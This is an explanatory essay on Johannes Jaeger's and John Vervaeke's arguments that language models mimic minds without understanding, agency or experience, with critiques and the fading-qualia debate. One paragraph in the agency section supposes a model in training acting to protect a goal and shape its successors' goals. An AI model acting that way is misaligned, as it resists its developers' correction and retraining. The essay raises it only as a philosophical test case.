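# Johannes Jaeger's conversations with John Vervaeke and others on AI, agency and meaning

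## Who is Johannes Jaeger, and where has he talked about AI?

Johannes Jaeger, who goes by Yogi, is a biologist turned philosopher in Vienna. In papers, talks and podcast interviews, he argues that present-day AI imitates what living minds produce but doesn't work as they do, and therefore lacks understanding, goals of its own and experience. His main example is the large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Part of the argument comes from John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto. In 2024, Jaeger, Vervaeke and three others wrote a long paper arguing against the view that thinking is a form of computation, which they call extremely popular among scientists and philosophers.

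### From the laboratory to philosophy

Jaeger began as an experimental biologist. In *BI 118 Johannes Jäger* (2021), an interview for Brain Inspired, a podcast on neuroscience and AI, he describes running a lab at the Centre for Genomic Regulation in Spain. The lab studied the gene networks that control the early development of flies, and how those networks evolve. He combined experiments with mathematical models from dynamical systems theory, which uses equations to describe how a system changes over time. The lab closed in 2015. He also briefly directed a small institute for the philosophy of science just outside Vienna, and by 2021 he considered his move away from empirical science irreversible.

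He now works largely freelance. In Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), he says that his last academic position ended ten years earlier, that he has struggled to make ends meet, and that he has a high-school teaching diploma as insurance. Some weeks he teaches both PhD students and schoolchildren. But he is also associate faculty at the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, and his 2024 papers also list the University of Vienna's philosophy department as an address. He and the philosopher Tarja Knuuttila lead a project hosted by the department, "Pushing the Boundaries".

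Before he criticised AI, Jaeger made a similar complaint about his own models. In a dynamical model, the equations stay fixed while the numbers change. But a living thing keeps changing its own structure, he told Brain Inspired in 2021, so even a model of a process is static in the respect that interested him. He had met this idea as a master's student in south-west England, when he read the biologist Francisco Varela. Varela helped develop the concept of autopoiesis, or self-manufacture, the idea that a cell makes and maintains its own parts.

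### His terms and his thesis

Engineers make an LLM by training a program on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They then usually train it further to answer questions, reason or carry out tasks. The program splits a user's words into small pieces called tokens and uses patterns from its training to compute which tokens should follow. Jaeger does not think the further training changes anything fundamental. He calls "reasoning model" a misleading name because he thinks such a model still reproduces patterns, though some of them now come from exercises set after the main training.

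Jaeger (2023) defines an algorithm in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* as a sequence of precisely defined operations that reliably performs some computation, typically to solve a specific problem. He deliberately makes the definition broad enough to include procedures that run forever, run in many parallel threads, or choose some steps by chance. An LLM that picks its next word partly at random is therefore an algorithm in his sense, and so is nearly anything else that runs on a digital computer.

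Computationalism is the view that minds are computations, so that a brain and a suitably programmed computer would be doing the same kind of thing. In its strongest form, it is the view that a Turing machine, the idealised computer Alan Turing described in 1936, could carry out every physical process. Jaeger objects that Turing was modelling a person who calculates by rote. In his view, a computer can simulate a brain or a storm without the brain or the storm being a computation.

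Jaeger would like to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry", meaning algorithms that imitate what living minds produce. Where the imitation is useful to people, he prefers "intelligence augmentation", meaning the use of computers to strengthen human thinking. He has said that "algorithmic mimicry" will not catch on.

In the 2023 paper, Jaeger argues that organisms and algorithms differ in three ways that make artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the breadth of a human mind, extremely unlikely within current AI research. First, organisms manufacture themselves, which gives them goals of their own, whereas an algorithm gets its goals from people. Second, the counterparts of software and hardware in an organism continually produce each other, while engineers design computers to keep the two apart. Third, organisms live in a large world, where most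 problems are ill-defined and cues are scarce or ambiguous, whereas an algorithm has only a small world, like that of chess, in which every option is defined in advance. Jaeger concludes that an LLM has next to no chance of ever becoming an agent, and he predicts that AGI, if anyone creates it, will come out of a biological laboratory.

Jaeger's view of AI depends a good deal on what he counts as intelligence. He lists seven components and thinks only three can be put into formal rules: reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. The other four are common sense, setting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity and finding new ways to represent what one knows. He conceded to Brain Inspired in 2026 that current AI shows plenty of intelligent behaviour if one equates intelligence with problem solving. But he objects that this standard dates only from around the Second World War and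 leaves out finding the problem in the first place.

Jaeger posted the first version of the paper on 27 June 2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and revised it three times. The journal *Neurons, Behavior, Data Analysis, and Theory* published it as a commentary on 26 February 2024. In it he places himself "very firmly" with those who call LLMs "stochastic parrots", a phrase that the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors used in 2021 for programs that string words together without reference to meaning. In a 2026 interview, however, he said it was not a very good term and that he would rather think of an LLM as a very complex tool whose output makes sense only when a human user makes sense of it.

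### John Vervaeke and the joint paper

Vervaeke has taught at Toronto since 1994, according to The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast that devoted five episodes to his ideas. He directs the university's cognitive science program and is best known outside it for *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, a lecture series on YouTube. The podcast The Great Simplification introduced him in 2025 as a researcher on intelligence, rationality, wisdom and meaning in life. The "meaning crisis" is his name for a loss of connection that he sees in modern societies. He argues that modernity separated the search for meaning from the search for wisdom, a claim he discussed in The Ladder's *Healing the Meaning–Wisdom Divide*. He also argues that people now hold a scientific picture of the world in which they have no proper place.

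Vervaeke's technical work centres on relevance realization, his term for how a living being picks out what matters to it from an unlimited number of things it could attend to. He set out the theory in 2012 with Timothy Lillicrap and Blake Richards. In *The Metaphysics of Mattering*, he gives an everyday example. The information in an ordinary room, combined with everything a person remembers and every action open to them, yields more possibilities than anyone could check, yet people go straight to the few that matter. He regards this capacity as the core of general intelligence. He writes that LLMs lack it and are "parasites" on the human capacity, because people have already sorted the training data by what matters to them.

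Relevance realization links Vervaeke's concern with meaning to Jaeger's concern with life, and it became their joint project. The published version of Jaeger's mimicry paper already draws on Vervaeke's 2012 work. *Naturalizing relevance realization*, published in *Frontiers in Psychology* on 25 June 2024, argues that every organism, even a bacterium, realizes relevance and that no algorithm can fully capture how. Jaeger and Vervaeke wrote it with Anna Riedl, from a cognitive science program at the University of Vienna, and Alex Djedovic and Denis Walsh, both at Toronto.

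It is hard to tell who contributed what, because the paper credits all five authors with the same work, from conception through first draft to final editing. The reference list gives some hints. Relevance realization comes from Vervaeke, and Walsh had earlier developed "agential emergentism", the position that agency is a real and basic property of living things. Djedovic had written a doctoral thesis on natural agency. Riedl and Vervaeke had collaborated on rationality, a project also listed in Vervaeke's CV on the University of Toronto website. The paper cites Jaeger for its claims about AI, but no given sentence can safely be attributed to him or Vervaeke alone.

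The paper is also the documented exchange between Jaeger and Vervaeke. Jaeger has talked about AI with other people, but searches under both names bring up no recorded conversation between the two. The episodes of Vervaeke's podcast from February to June 2026, as listed on Play Podcasts' *Dr. John Vervaeke* page, feature other guests. An older recording may exist among the feed's 245 episodes.

### The public exchanges, 2021 to 2026

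In the first of these conversations, Paul Middlebrooks, who hosts Brain Inspired, invited Jaeger on in November 2021 after taking his online course, *Beyond Networks*, 48 videos on the evolution of living systems. They mainly discussed whether evolutionary theory needs a place for agency, the capacity of organisms to act for goals of their own. AI came up little, and mostly through Middlebrooks, who often discusses artificial neural networks as models of the brain and suspected that Jaeger's doubts about gene networks applied to them too. In a recorded question, the geneticist Kevin Mitchell asked whether this holistic way of thinking was gaining ground. Jaeger answered that it wasn't gaining much in mainstream genetics, where people are under pressure to produce data and have trouble seeing a practical use for such theory.

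Jaeger soon began to address AI as a subject of its own. He published a paper with Andrea Roli and Stuart Kauffman on the limits of artificial general intelligence in 2022, and the mimicry paper followed in 2023. When he appeared on the Futurati Podcast on 10 April 2024, he had been invited to discuss AI, and biology now served as evidence in that discussion. Fowler (2024), in *Algorithms won't get us to AGI*, presents him as someone who can test the claim, common since the release of ChatGPT, that AGI has arrived or is close. The conversation also covered relevance realization, two months before the joint paper came out.

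Balázs Kégl, who has co-written a paper calling for AI with a body, recorded a longer and more searching conversation with Jaeger for his podcast "I, scientist". The episode, *Johannes Jaeger*, dates from about 16 September 2024, judging by the time stamp on its cover image at Acast. Kégl opens his notes to the episode by asking whether AI will take away people's agency, extend it, or be given agency itself. He also put to Jaeger two questions from Csaba Szepesvári, a machine-learning researcher, about weak points in the view that cognition is not computation. The first was whether computation could still approximate cognition well. Jaeger granted that it could, but denied that this would show how cognition works. The second was whether any scientific test could bear on the view. That question is harder for Jaeger, since he holds that the framing of a problem comes before the science.

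By then he was also discussing the beliefs of the people who build the technology. Kégl's notes already link to a blog post by Jaeger on "the cult of techno-transcendentalism". The programme of the 39th Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference held in Germany in December 2025, lists a talk on the same theme by Jäger and ElleJay, *Tech-Transcendentalism as Hypermodern Myth and Neofeudal Ideology*. The abstract describes the transhumanist hopes of technology libertarians as a salvation myth that serves a feudal society. No recording or report confirms that the talk took place.

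In 2026 Jaeger was a guest on Theory of Change, Matthew Sheffield's podcast about politics and ideas. Sheffield opens the episode, *How you think about minds influences how you view the world*, by asking what minds are and whether anyone knows what it means to think like a human. He has written on the subject and largely agrees with Jaeger, so the conversation is more a joint explanation than an interview. He wants to know what the belief that minds are computers implies for technology and public policy. Jaeger answers partly with history, tracing the idea that living bodies are machines to Descartes, some 400 years ago. He thinks the idea that the whole world is a computer is only 30 or 40 years old.

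Jaeger returned to Brain Inspired on 1 July 2026, this time to discuss AI and agency for an hour and a half. The host, Middlebrooks, began with "The Cyborg Myth", a paper in which Jaeger disputes that a person could swap their neurons for artificial parts one by one and remain the same mind. Middlebrooks pushed back a little, asking why replacing a single neuron should matter when a person with a prosthetic hand is clearly still the same person. He also had a practical interest, since he hopes to bring Jaeger's kind of theoretical biology into experiments on brains. Jaeger returned most often to the word "judgment", by which he means deciding what is good, bad or worth solving, as opposed to solving a problem already set.

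Judgment also links his biology to his criticism of the industry, because he thinks a company that replaces its staff with software will find that the software has no judgment and cannot bear responsibility. He is writing a book, *Beyond the Age of Machines*, and posting it on the website Expanding Possibilities as he goes.

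## Why does Jaeger say that language models do not understand?

Jaeger distinguishes solving a problem from identifying one. He says computers can solve problems, often better than people, but can't identify them, which is where he thinks getting to know the world starts. So in his view, an LLM could answer every question correctly and still understand none of them.

### From solving problems to framing them

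Jaeger's argument starts from a definition of problem solving by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research. They described it as a search for a sequence of permitted operations that leads from an initial state to a goal state. On Brain Inspired, Jaeger argued against equating intelligence with this ability. He cited the Marquis de Condorcet and Charles Babbage, who, according to Jaeger, saw rationality as mainly a matter of good judgment.

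All but trivial problems have far too many possible sequences to try. Simon's answer was heuristics, rules of thumb that ignore most of the information and usually work well enough. Jaeger and colleagues agree that living beings depend on them. But each rule of thumb works only on certain kinds of problem, so someone has to recognise which kind they are facing. To do that, they must already have separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones, which is what the rule of thumb was supposed to help with.

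A chess program doesn't face this difficulty. The number of possible games is astronomical, but the program can start searching at once because it can list the legal moves in any position and the rules define what counts as winning. Jaeger contrasts chess with an ordinary encounter with one's surroundings, where cues are scarce and ambiguous and it isn't clear what matters. He doesn't give a concrete example, but one would be a neighbour who stops someone on the stairs and says that it was loud last night. This may be a complaint, an apology, small talk or the start of a request for help. The relevant facts might include a party, a sick child, a quarrel last spring or the neighbour's tone of voice, and the list has no limit. There is no fixed set of permitted replies either. Searching for the best apology makes sense only after the listener has done the hard part, which is deciding that the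 remark is a complaint and that the aim is to stay on good terms.

Jaeger and colleagues give several reasons why an algorithm cannot take over that first step. Nobody can list in advance all the features that might matter. There may be infinitely many, because one can always divide a situation more finely or along different lines. The relevant features also share no property by which a program could recognise them, since what is relevant in one situation can be irrelevant in another. And searching for the right search space would require a second search space, which would itself have to be found, and so on without end. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that framing, which turns an ill-defined situation into something one can compute on, is not itself a computation.

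An algorithm works within a fixed stock of variables, rules and data, which Jaeger calls its digital ontology, and has no other frame to switch to. The frame problem is the difficulty of giving a machine a way to tell which facts bear on a situation without checking them all. Jaeger therefore thinks that this problem does not even arise inside the program. It arises for the engineers, who have to build in the relevant distinctions beforehand. In machine learning they do so indirectly, by choosing the data and deciding what the training rewards, but in his view the frame still comes from outside. He uses the same point to explain the roboticist Hans Moravec's paradox that computers do well at many tasks people find hard and badly at many that people find easy.

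### The seven marks of general intelligence

Jaeger's 2023 paper applies the same argument to seven components of intelligence, a list he takes from the AI researcher Herbert Roitblat. He argues that formal rules can cover only reasoning, problem solving and learning, and learning only where the result can be stated in explicit propositions. The other four are excluded, in his view, for different reasons. Common sense applies only in the concrete circumstances of a living social being. An algorithm's goals come with its instructions, data and computing environment. An algorithm cannot deal with ambiguity because everything in a formal system already has a definite place, so there are "no double-entendres" in it. And a new representation would require a second frame.

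Some of this reads oddly in late 2026, when LLMs can explain double entendres well. Jaeger's theory can accommodate that, because the joint paper says that a program can imitate relevance realization but cannot capture it completely, since some "semantic residue" will always escape definition. Read this way, the list cannot serve as a test for machines, because Jaeger can count any success as imitation. But in 2023 he also wrote that algorithms cannot compete with people in situations that call for the other four abilities, which is a claim about performance that can be tested against evidence.

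### Where the meaning in an answer comes from

If the program understands nothing, the sense in its answers must come from somewhere else, and Jaeger named three sources in his conversation with Sheffield. People select and format the training data, which puts a great deal of human meaning into it. People also set the training targets, and the user writes a prompt. In between, Jaeger says, the program reproduces very complex patterns. He calls this syntax, the handling of symbols by rule without regard to what they stand for.

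In the example of the neighbour on the stairs, a user who types in the remark, mentions last spring's quarrel and asks for a polite reply has already done much of the framing. The program receives a few relevant facts, in words, and a goal. Jaeger adds that the people who prepare the data are so remote from users that users overlook their contribution and credit the machine with it.

In 2023, Jaeger mentions the rival view that a large enough network might pick up meaning from the relations among words alone. He replies that such a network only groups words by how they occur together, so it relates symbols only to other symbols. He relies here on the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who hold that meaning depends on what a speaker intends to communicate. Anyone who thinks that a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other words will not find this reply conclusive.

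Jaeger changed his mind about the phrase "stochastic parrot". He began to tell Sheffield why but broke off. His theory suggests two possible reasons. A parrot is alive, so on his account it can pick out what matters to it, which he thinks no LLM can do. The phrase also attributes the activity to the program, while he wants to attribute it to the user.

Jaeger goes too far when he says, on Brain Inspired, that LLMs make things up all the time and are sometimes accurate by accident. A program that was right only by accident would be right far less often than current models are. His theory requires only the weaker claim that it makes no difference to the program whether an answer is true. Vervaeke makes that claim too in Climbing Mount Sophia's *Wisdom in the Age of AI*, a discussion from early 2024, when he says that these machines confabulate and don't care that they do.

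### What Vervaeke's theory contributes

In *Meaning at Risk in the Age of Automated Information Processing*, Vervaeke gives the argument a form that doesn't start from biology. He argues that representations, inferences and rules, which usually serve to explain thinking, all presuppose relevance. Seeing an object as a cup means singling out the few of its countless properties that matter for the task at hand. The statement "today will be windy" has endless implications, and people draw different ones depending on whether they mean to go sailing, fly a kite or stay in and watch films. This point about inferences comes from Jerry Fodor, one of the founders of the computational theory of mind. Following the rule "be kind" means doing one thing for a child and another for a stranger, and any rules for applying it would need further rules.

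Vervaeke concludes that relevance realization happens below the level of statements and inferences. He distinguishes four kinds of knowing. Propositional knowing is knowing that something is so, and procedural knowing is knowing how to do something. Perspectival knowing is knowing what it is like to be in a situation. Participatory knowing comes from the kind of being one is and the role one has in the world. In *Mentoring the Machines*, another interview from 2024, he tells Into the Impossible that current LLMs have no procedural, perspectival or participatory knowing.

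Vervaeke's earlier account of relevance realization creates a difficulty for his joint project with Jaeger. In that account, opposed tendencies keep correcting each other. For example, an agent shifts its resources between exploring and exploiting what it already knows, or between focusing its attention and spreading it. Jaeger, Vervaeke and their colleagues write that this account remains "embedded in a thoroughly computationalist framework", because it treats the allocation of resources as a repeated procedure and takes the agent's goals for granted. They say they want to ground the account in biology, not oppose it. But if relevance realization can be a procedure of this kind, someone could program it, unless relevance also requires goals of one's own. David Chapman, a writer whose PhD thesis dealt with the same problem, thinks the account is probably wrong, though he gives no reasons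 and says that he doesn't know Vervaeke's work well.

Vervaeke thinks a machine could, in principle, realize relevance. He told Into the Impossible that people could build machines with all four kinds of knowing. Such a machine would have to be autopoietic, meaning that it makes and maintains itself, so that it had real needs. It would not have to share human evolutionary history or be made of the same material as a brain. He told Climbing Mount Sophia that there is no artificial intelligence without artificial life. He calls this a threshold, meaning that societies will have to choose whether to build such machines.

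Jaeger doesn't rule it out either. On Brain Inspired, he agreed with the host that he wasn't opposed to the idea that someone could build a device with judgment, and added that its design would be radically different from that of today's computers. He and Vervaeke agree that LLMs lack relevance realization because they don't manufacture themselves. They differ on how close we are to machines that do. Jaeger says that nobody is actively pursuing hardware that makes itself, whereas Vervaeke said in 2024 that artificial life projects were already under way. Vervaeke has co-written a book on how to raise such machines well, while Jaeger's 2023 paper treats the prospect of them as a distraction from the AI that exists.

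Jaeger and Vervaeke also differ on how intelligent LLMs are. Jaeger sees no trace of general intelligence in them. Vervaeke's position has changed, or at least his wording has. In early 2024 he told Climbing Mount Sophia that LLMs had no general intelligence in the psychologist's sense, in which a person's score on one test predicts their score on another. His evidence was that a model could score in the top tenth on a law exam but couldn't write a good eleventh-grade philosophy essay. That comparison is now out of date. The notes to his 2025 lecture *What AI Can Never Be* say that LLMs have forms of generalized intelligence but lack embodiment, caring and participatory knowing. In his essay on meaning, he describes artificial general intelligence as already changing how people live.

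### Does the regress prove what Jaeger needs?

The infinite regress shows that nobody can frame every problem by first searching for a frame, but it doesn't show that only a non-computational process can end the regress. Jaeger's favourite example, the bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from toxins, suggests otherwise. He told Sheffield that it does this "very mechanistically", because evolution has built the distinction into it. Training might similarly build distinctions into a network, which could then respond to what is relevant without searching for it. Jaeger can answer that the bacterium's distinctions serve its own survival, and that evolution keeps producing new ones that nobody could have listed. But that answer relies on his views about biology and no longer on the regress.

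Jaeger and colleagues also appeal to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, according to which any sufficiently complicated formal system leaves some truths unproved. They suggest that if mathematics can't be completely formalised, it isn't surprising that the world can't be either. This analogy doesn't show that a program must fail at any particular task that people manage. An online reviewer objects that Jaeger and colleagues consider only the classical notion of computation, and thinks that unconventional kinds of computing might solve the problem of relevance.

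Szepesvári's two questions to Jaeger address the same weak points. After Jaeger had granted that computation could approximate cognition well, the conversation turned to whether predicting something is the same as understanding it. Kégl's notes record the reply that understanding needs the right concepts. This is a fair point about science, since a model can predict the tides and get their cause wrong, but it concedes a lot about machines. If an approximation can be good enough for every practical purpose, the claim that cognition isn't computation doesn't imply that LLMs will fail at any particular task, and Jaeger needs another reason for saying what they will never do.

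Kégl records no direct answer to the other question, whether any scientific test could bear on the claim. But Jaeger told Brain Inspired that scientists' concepts shape which experiments they design and which answers they accept, and that he builds his own concepts to suit his task of understanding how living things differ from machines. He regards computationalism as an untested assumption too. If so, an experiment cannot refute either view directly, and the choice between them depends on which is more useful for research. That position is reasonable, but it fits badly with the word "never".

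### The predictions of July 2026

Jaeger knows that "never" sounds rash. He told Brain Inspired that he says it because relevance realization is logically inconsistent with the design of current machines, which is not an empirical argument. But in the same conversation he also made two empirical claims, either of which could be false even if the logical argument were sound. He said that models had lately been plateauing because large neural networks had reached the limit of what machine learning could do with them, and that AI had made "absolutely zero progress" on the frame problem since the 1950s.

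The claim that models have reached a plateau seems to conflict with what he said next, that developers were already using "tricks" to make them better. His example was the further training that produces reasoning models. If that training makes models better, they haven't reached a plateau, even if making networks bigger now improves them less than it used to.

An algorithm's success at hard mathematics would not count against the logical claim. In 2023, Jaeger had already listed intricate proofs with many steps among the tasks at which algorithms outperform people. A formal proof is also a small world in his strict sense because, as in chess, the rules determine which steps are legal and what counts as finishing. But success at finding proofs is harder to reconcile with the part of the theory that comes from Vervaeke. From any point in a proof, the legal next steps lead to more possibilities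 than anyone could check, and nearly all of them are useless. Finding the proof requires ignoring almost all of them without examining them, which is how Vervaeke describes relevance realization.

Whether AI has made progress on the frame problem depends on what one means by the problem and by progress. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised it in 1969 as a difficulty for AI systems based on logic, so "since the 1950s" cannot be taken literally. Philosophers later widened it into the general question of how anything tells what is relevant, and Jaeger uses this version. Machines have become much better at picking out what matters in a task, which is progress in one sense. No machine exists to which anything matters, but if progress means building one, the claim that there has been none only repeats the logical claim.

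A test from August 2026 comes closer to what Jaeger means by judgment. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The test includes only verdicts that experienced researchers felt strongly confident in after talking through their disagreements. On the 92 pairs, the estimated agreement among humans was 77%. Anthropic's model Fable 5 reached 60%, while random guessing would score about 50%.

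A score of 60% shows that a model is worse than people at something, but it doesn't confirm the logical argument, because a later model may close the gap. A perfect score on *TASTE* wouldn't refute Jaeger either, because the test measures agreement with human preferences, and he could call that agreement mimicry. Szepesvári's question about a test is still open.

### When people still set the task

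In *TASTE*, people set the task and decided what counted as a good verdict. A mathematician who asks an LLM for a proof also supplies the statement to prove. So neither case contradicts Jaeger's claim that an algorithm gets its goals from outside.

But the line between setting a problem and solving it is less sharp than his argument requires. Carrying out the instruction "prove this theorem" means repeatedly deciding which intermediate statement to try and which to drop, and each of these is a small problem that the solver has to pick out. Jaeger can reply that all of these problems lie inside a formal system whose rules people wrote. That reply is weaker for a task such as planning a series of experiments, where each result can change what it makes sense to ask next, though people may still decide what counts as success.

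Human employees also work on problems that others have set, and nobody concludes that they don't understand what they are doing. So the source of the task can't be what separates an LLM from a person. Jaeger also needs the premise that nothing is good or bad for a machine, because it doesn't have to do anything to keep existing.

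## Can a machine be an agent or be conscious, in Jaeger's view?

Jaeger concludes that no present-day computer program is an agent or has experience, however well it performs, because he holds that nothing is good or bad for a machine. He expects that people could one day build an agent, but he would call it a living being.

### How a cell comes to have goals

A candle flame and a bacterium both last only as long as energy flows through them. Jaeger told Brain Inspired that the flame just gives the energy off, while the bacterium puts as much as it can back into building and repairing its own body. He makes a similar point to schoolchildren with a tree and a car. The tree builds its wood from carbon it takes out of the air, whereas the car burns its fuel and expels the remains.

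Jaeger takes his account of how a cell builds itself from the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr. *The Cyborg Myth* (Jaeger, 2026) describes three processes that depend on one another. The cell's metabolism links amino acids into chains. The chains fold into working proteins, but only in a fluid of the right acidity and saltiness. Proteins in the cell's membrane, which are also folded chains, keep the fluid that way by controlling what passes in and out. Food and energy come from outside, but the cell makes everything that keeps the three processes running. This is autopoiesis, and Jaeger treats it as the basis of organismic agency, the capacity to act for goals of one's own.

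A cell that stops this work dies. Jaeger wrote in 2023 that its first goal is therefore to go on existing, and nobody gave it that goal. Sugar keeps a bacterium's work going and a toxin stops it, so the sugar is good for the bacterium and the toxin is bad. The bacterium doesn't need to know this, because evolution has equipped it to swim towards the sugar and away from the toxin. Sugar is neither good nor bad for a grain of sand, because the grain does nothing to remain a grain. A computer program is like the sand in this respect. Someone can store it, delete it and load it again years later, and it will run as before.

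Jaeger's notion of a goal involves no thought or intention. He counts a creeper that finds a pole and climbs it towards the light as a slow agent. But he also requires that an agent could have acted otherwise, which is harder to accept for a bacterium. He argues that people descend from something like a bacterium, so at some point such a cell must have done something unexpected. A copying error in its DNA could explain that just as well, even if the cell could not have acted otherwise. Jaeger holds that natural selection needs agents to work on and so can't have produced the first ones, but he mostly asserts this in the interview.

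### Why he avoids the term "AI agent"

Software companies use "agent" for a program that works through a list of tasks without asking for instructions at every step. Jaeger accepts that such programs have some autonomy, since they can choose which task to do next. But he argues that they act on behalf of a person or an organisation, and that their goals come from outside even when training sets them only indirectly. In the conversation with Sheffield, he gives the example of OpenClaw, an agent program with a "soul file" in which a person describes the personality it should have. He says people are then amazed that the program has the personality they wrote for it.

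Having goals that come from someone else doesn't rule out agency, though, just as it doesn't rule out understanding in an employee. People bred sheepdogs to herd, but on Jaeger's account the dogs are still agents because they also have to keep themselves alive.

Suppose a model in training worked out how its actions would shape later models, and acted to protect a goal it believed its developers wanted. The content of the goal would still come from people, as Jaeger would expect. But the model would help decide which goals its successors had, so "imposed from outside" would no longer fully describe where those goals came from. Jaeger could answer that the model would lose nothing if the goal changed.

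He also points out that engineers keep a computer's software separate from its hardware so that one machine can run any program. A program can rewrite its data and even its own instructions, but it can't rebuild the chip. A cell has no such division. Its DNA is the nearest thing it has to software. The cell copies a stretch of DNA into RNA and uses the RNA to assemble a protein. Some of these proteins attach to the DNA and control which stretches the cell reads next. The proteins that read the DNA are also made from instructions in it, as if a computer program kept producing the processor that runs it. Jaeger thinks a robot running a program still differs from a cell in this way, because engineers have to supply its sensors and motors.

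In *The Cyborg Myth*, Jaeger considers the reply that software could run a factory that makes its own hardware. He answers that something would have to make the factory's machines, and something else the machines that make those, until someone outside stepped in. But a factory that could make all its own machines would need outside help only once, to get started. Jaeger acknowledges that cells pose a similar puzzle, because all the processes in a cell need one another, so it is hard to see how the first cell got started. His argument is stronger when he says that no such factory exists and that nobody is close to inventing one.

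### Does a chatbot experience anything?

Jaeger told Sheffield that ChatGPT doesn't exist between prompts, when there is only a pattern of magnetic bits on a disk. He thinks experience comes from the way a living mind continually updates its state in response to its surroundings. Even when a person is asleep or in a coma, their cells keep working to stay alive. He concludes that no algorithm of this kind can experience anything.

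The gap between prompts is by itself a weak reason to deny that a chatbot is conscious. It suggests that the chatbot has no experience while idle, but leaves open whether it has any while computing an answer, when each new word affects what it computes next. Engineers could also remove the gap by running a program all day on images from a camera. Jaeger wouldn't accept that program as conscious either, because it still wouldn't be making itself.

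So Jaeger needs a reason to think that experience requires self-manufacture. His reason is that a point of view begins with things being good or bad for someone. But in the 2023 paper, he uses "experience" so broadly that a single cell with no mental life has it. A program may well lack experience in that sense, but it doesn't follow that it couldn't feel pain, which is closer to what people want to know when they ask whether a chatbot is conscious.

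On Brain Inspired, Middlebrooks wondered why very bright people see consciousness in computers. His own father used to argue with the navigation system in the car. Jaeger said that early humans had to recognise other agents quickly, so people evolved a tendency to detect them that is easily set off. He added that people learn about the world largely through sight and language, which makes fluent text and lifelike pictures very persuasive. This is a good explanation of why someone might wrongly believe a chatbot is conscious. But people would have the same tendency if the chatbot were conscious, so the explanation can't settle whether it is.

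### The cyborg myth

Jaeger mainly argues against a thought experiment that many people take as support for computational functionalism, the view that anything with the right computational organisation has a mind, whatever it is made of. In it, a surgeon replaces one of a person's neurons with a chip that does exactly the same job, and the person's experience stays the same. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one at a time until the whole brain is electronic. If no single step made a difference, the electronic brain must be conscious too.

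Hans Moravec published a version of the argument in 1988, and the philosopher David Chalmers worked out another in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) describes the argument as a common challenge to theories that the mind is not purely physical. Jaeger attacked it in February 2026 in a talk at the Medical University of Vienna, where other speakers were discussing neural implants. He thinks the hope of uploading a mind to a computer depends on the same view of the mind as the argument does.

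Jaeger compares the argument to the ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced one by one. A shipwright can say exactly what a plank contributes to a ship, and a new plank of the same shape and material can do the same job. Jaeger argues that nobody can say exactly what a neuron contributes. It sends electrical pulses to other neurons, but it also responds to hormones and growth factors, interacts with other kinds of cell and keeps itself alive. What it does depends on where it is and what has happened to it before. An engineer who builds a chip to copy the pulses has assumed that only the pulses matter, which is what the argument was supposed to show. So nobody could be sure that the chip did everything the neuron had done.

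The thought experiment also assumes that the mind continues during each swap. Unlike a ship, which can go into dry dock for repairs, a brain has to keep running, and every swap takes some time. Perhaps consciousness would end at one particular swap. Jaeger says that only an experiment could rule this out, and that the argument's supporters have to provide it.

After giving the examples of the prosthetic hand and the single neuron, Middlebrooks asked where the limit was. He said he would probably still be the same person with a thousand neurons replaced by simple logic units. Jaeger agreed, at least for a while, and compared the question to how many hairs a man has to lose before he is bald. But he said that replacing some parts, such as a hand, is not enough for the argument, because one has to be able to carry the replacement through to the end. He would expect maintenance problems long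 before then, since neurons maintain themselves while present-day devices need someone to repair them. The person's brain would therefore need repairs every once in a while.

Middlebrooks then pointed out that a brain compensates even if someone removes part of it, and Jaeger agreed. Evolution makes living things highly redundant, so they can tolerate more replacement than an engineered device could. This helps Jaeger's case, because if a brain can manage without a given neuron, the lack of any change in a person after the first swap doesn't show that the chip does the neuron's job.

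In the end he told Middlebrooks that he wasn't saying complete replacement was impossible. But someone would have to do it, using devices that could improvise as cells do, and he was "pretty sure" anything less would eventually fail. The essay is less guarded and puts the chance of anyone becoming immortal by uploading at "basically zero".

### What Chalmers's argument needs

Chalmers defends the principle that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. He defines functional organisation as a pattern of cause and effect, specified by the number of components, the states each can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and on inputs.

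Chalmers supposes that the electronic duplicate has no experience and asks what happened as the neurons were replaced. If experience vanished at a single swap, it depended on one neuron, or even on a few molecules, and no known law of nature has such a sudden break. If it faded, there must be someone halfway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe sees a tepid pink where he used to see bright red. But his brain works as it did before, so he says that the players' uniforms are bright red, and he believes it. Joe is rational and attentive, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds it far more plausible that Joe's experience never faded.

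In Chalmers's other version, a surgeon installs a silicon copy of one small part of the brain next to the original, with a switch between them. If silicon produced a different experience, flipping the switch could make a red apple look blue and then red again without the person noticing. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doesn't find that absurd. If the signals reaching the front of the brain are the same, introspection might well miss a real change. Schwitzgebel accepts the silicon copy for the sake of argument and disputes what Chalmers infers from it, whereas Jaeger disputes that such a copy is possible.

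Chalmers had already dealt with much of Jaeger's criticism in 1995. His imaginary chips take in chemical signals as well as electrical ones, and he says that if the brain's glial cells matter, the surgeon must replace them too. So Jaeger is wrong to suggest that the argument considers only electrical pulses. Chalmers also considers whether chips might be unable to do what neurons do. In that case, he replies, there is no silicon duplicate, and his principle does not apply to silicon. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise notes that the principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed no conscious systems except those made of neurons, glia and the like.

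A limit on what engineers can list therefore doesn't refute Chalmers, because his principle concerns what would be true of a duplicate, whether or not anyone could build or check one. Jaeger and Chalmers could both be right on this point. But the limit matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to move into a computer, because if a chip can't duplicate a neuron, the principle doesn't support that hope.

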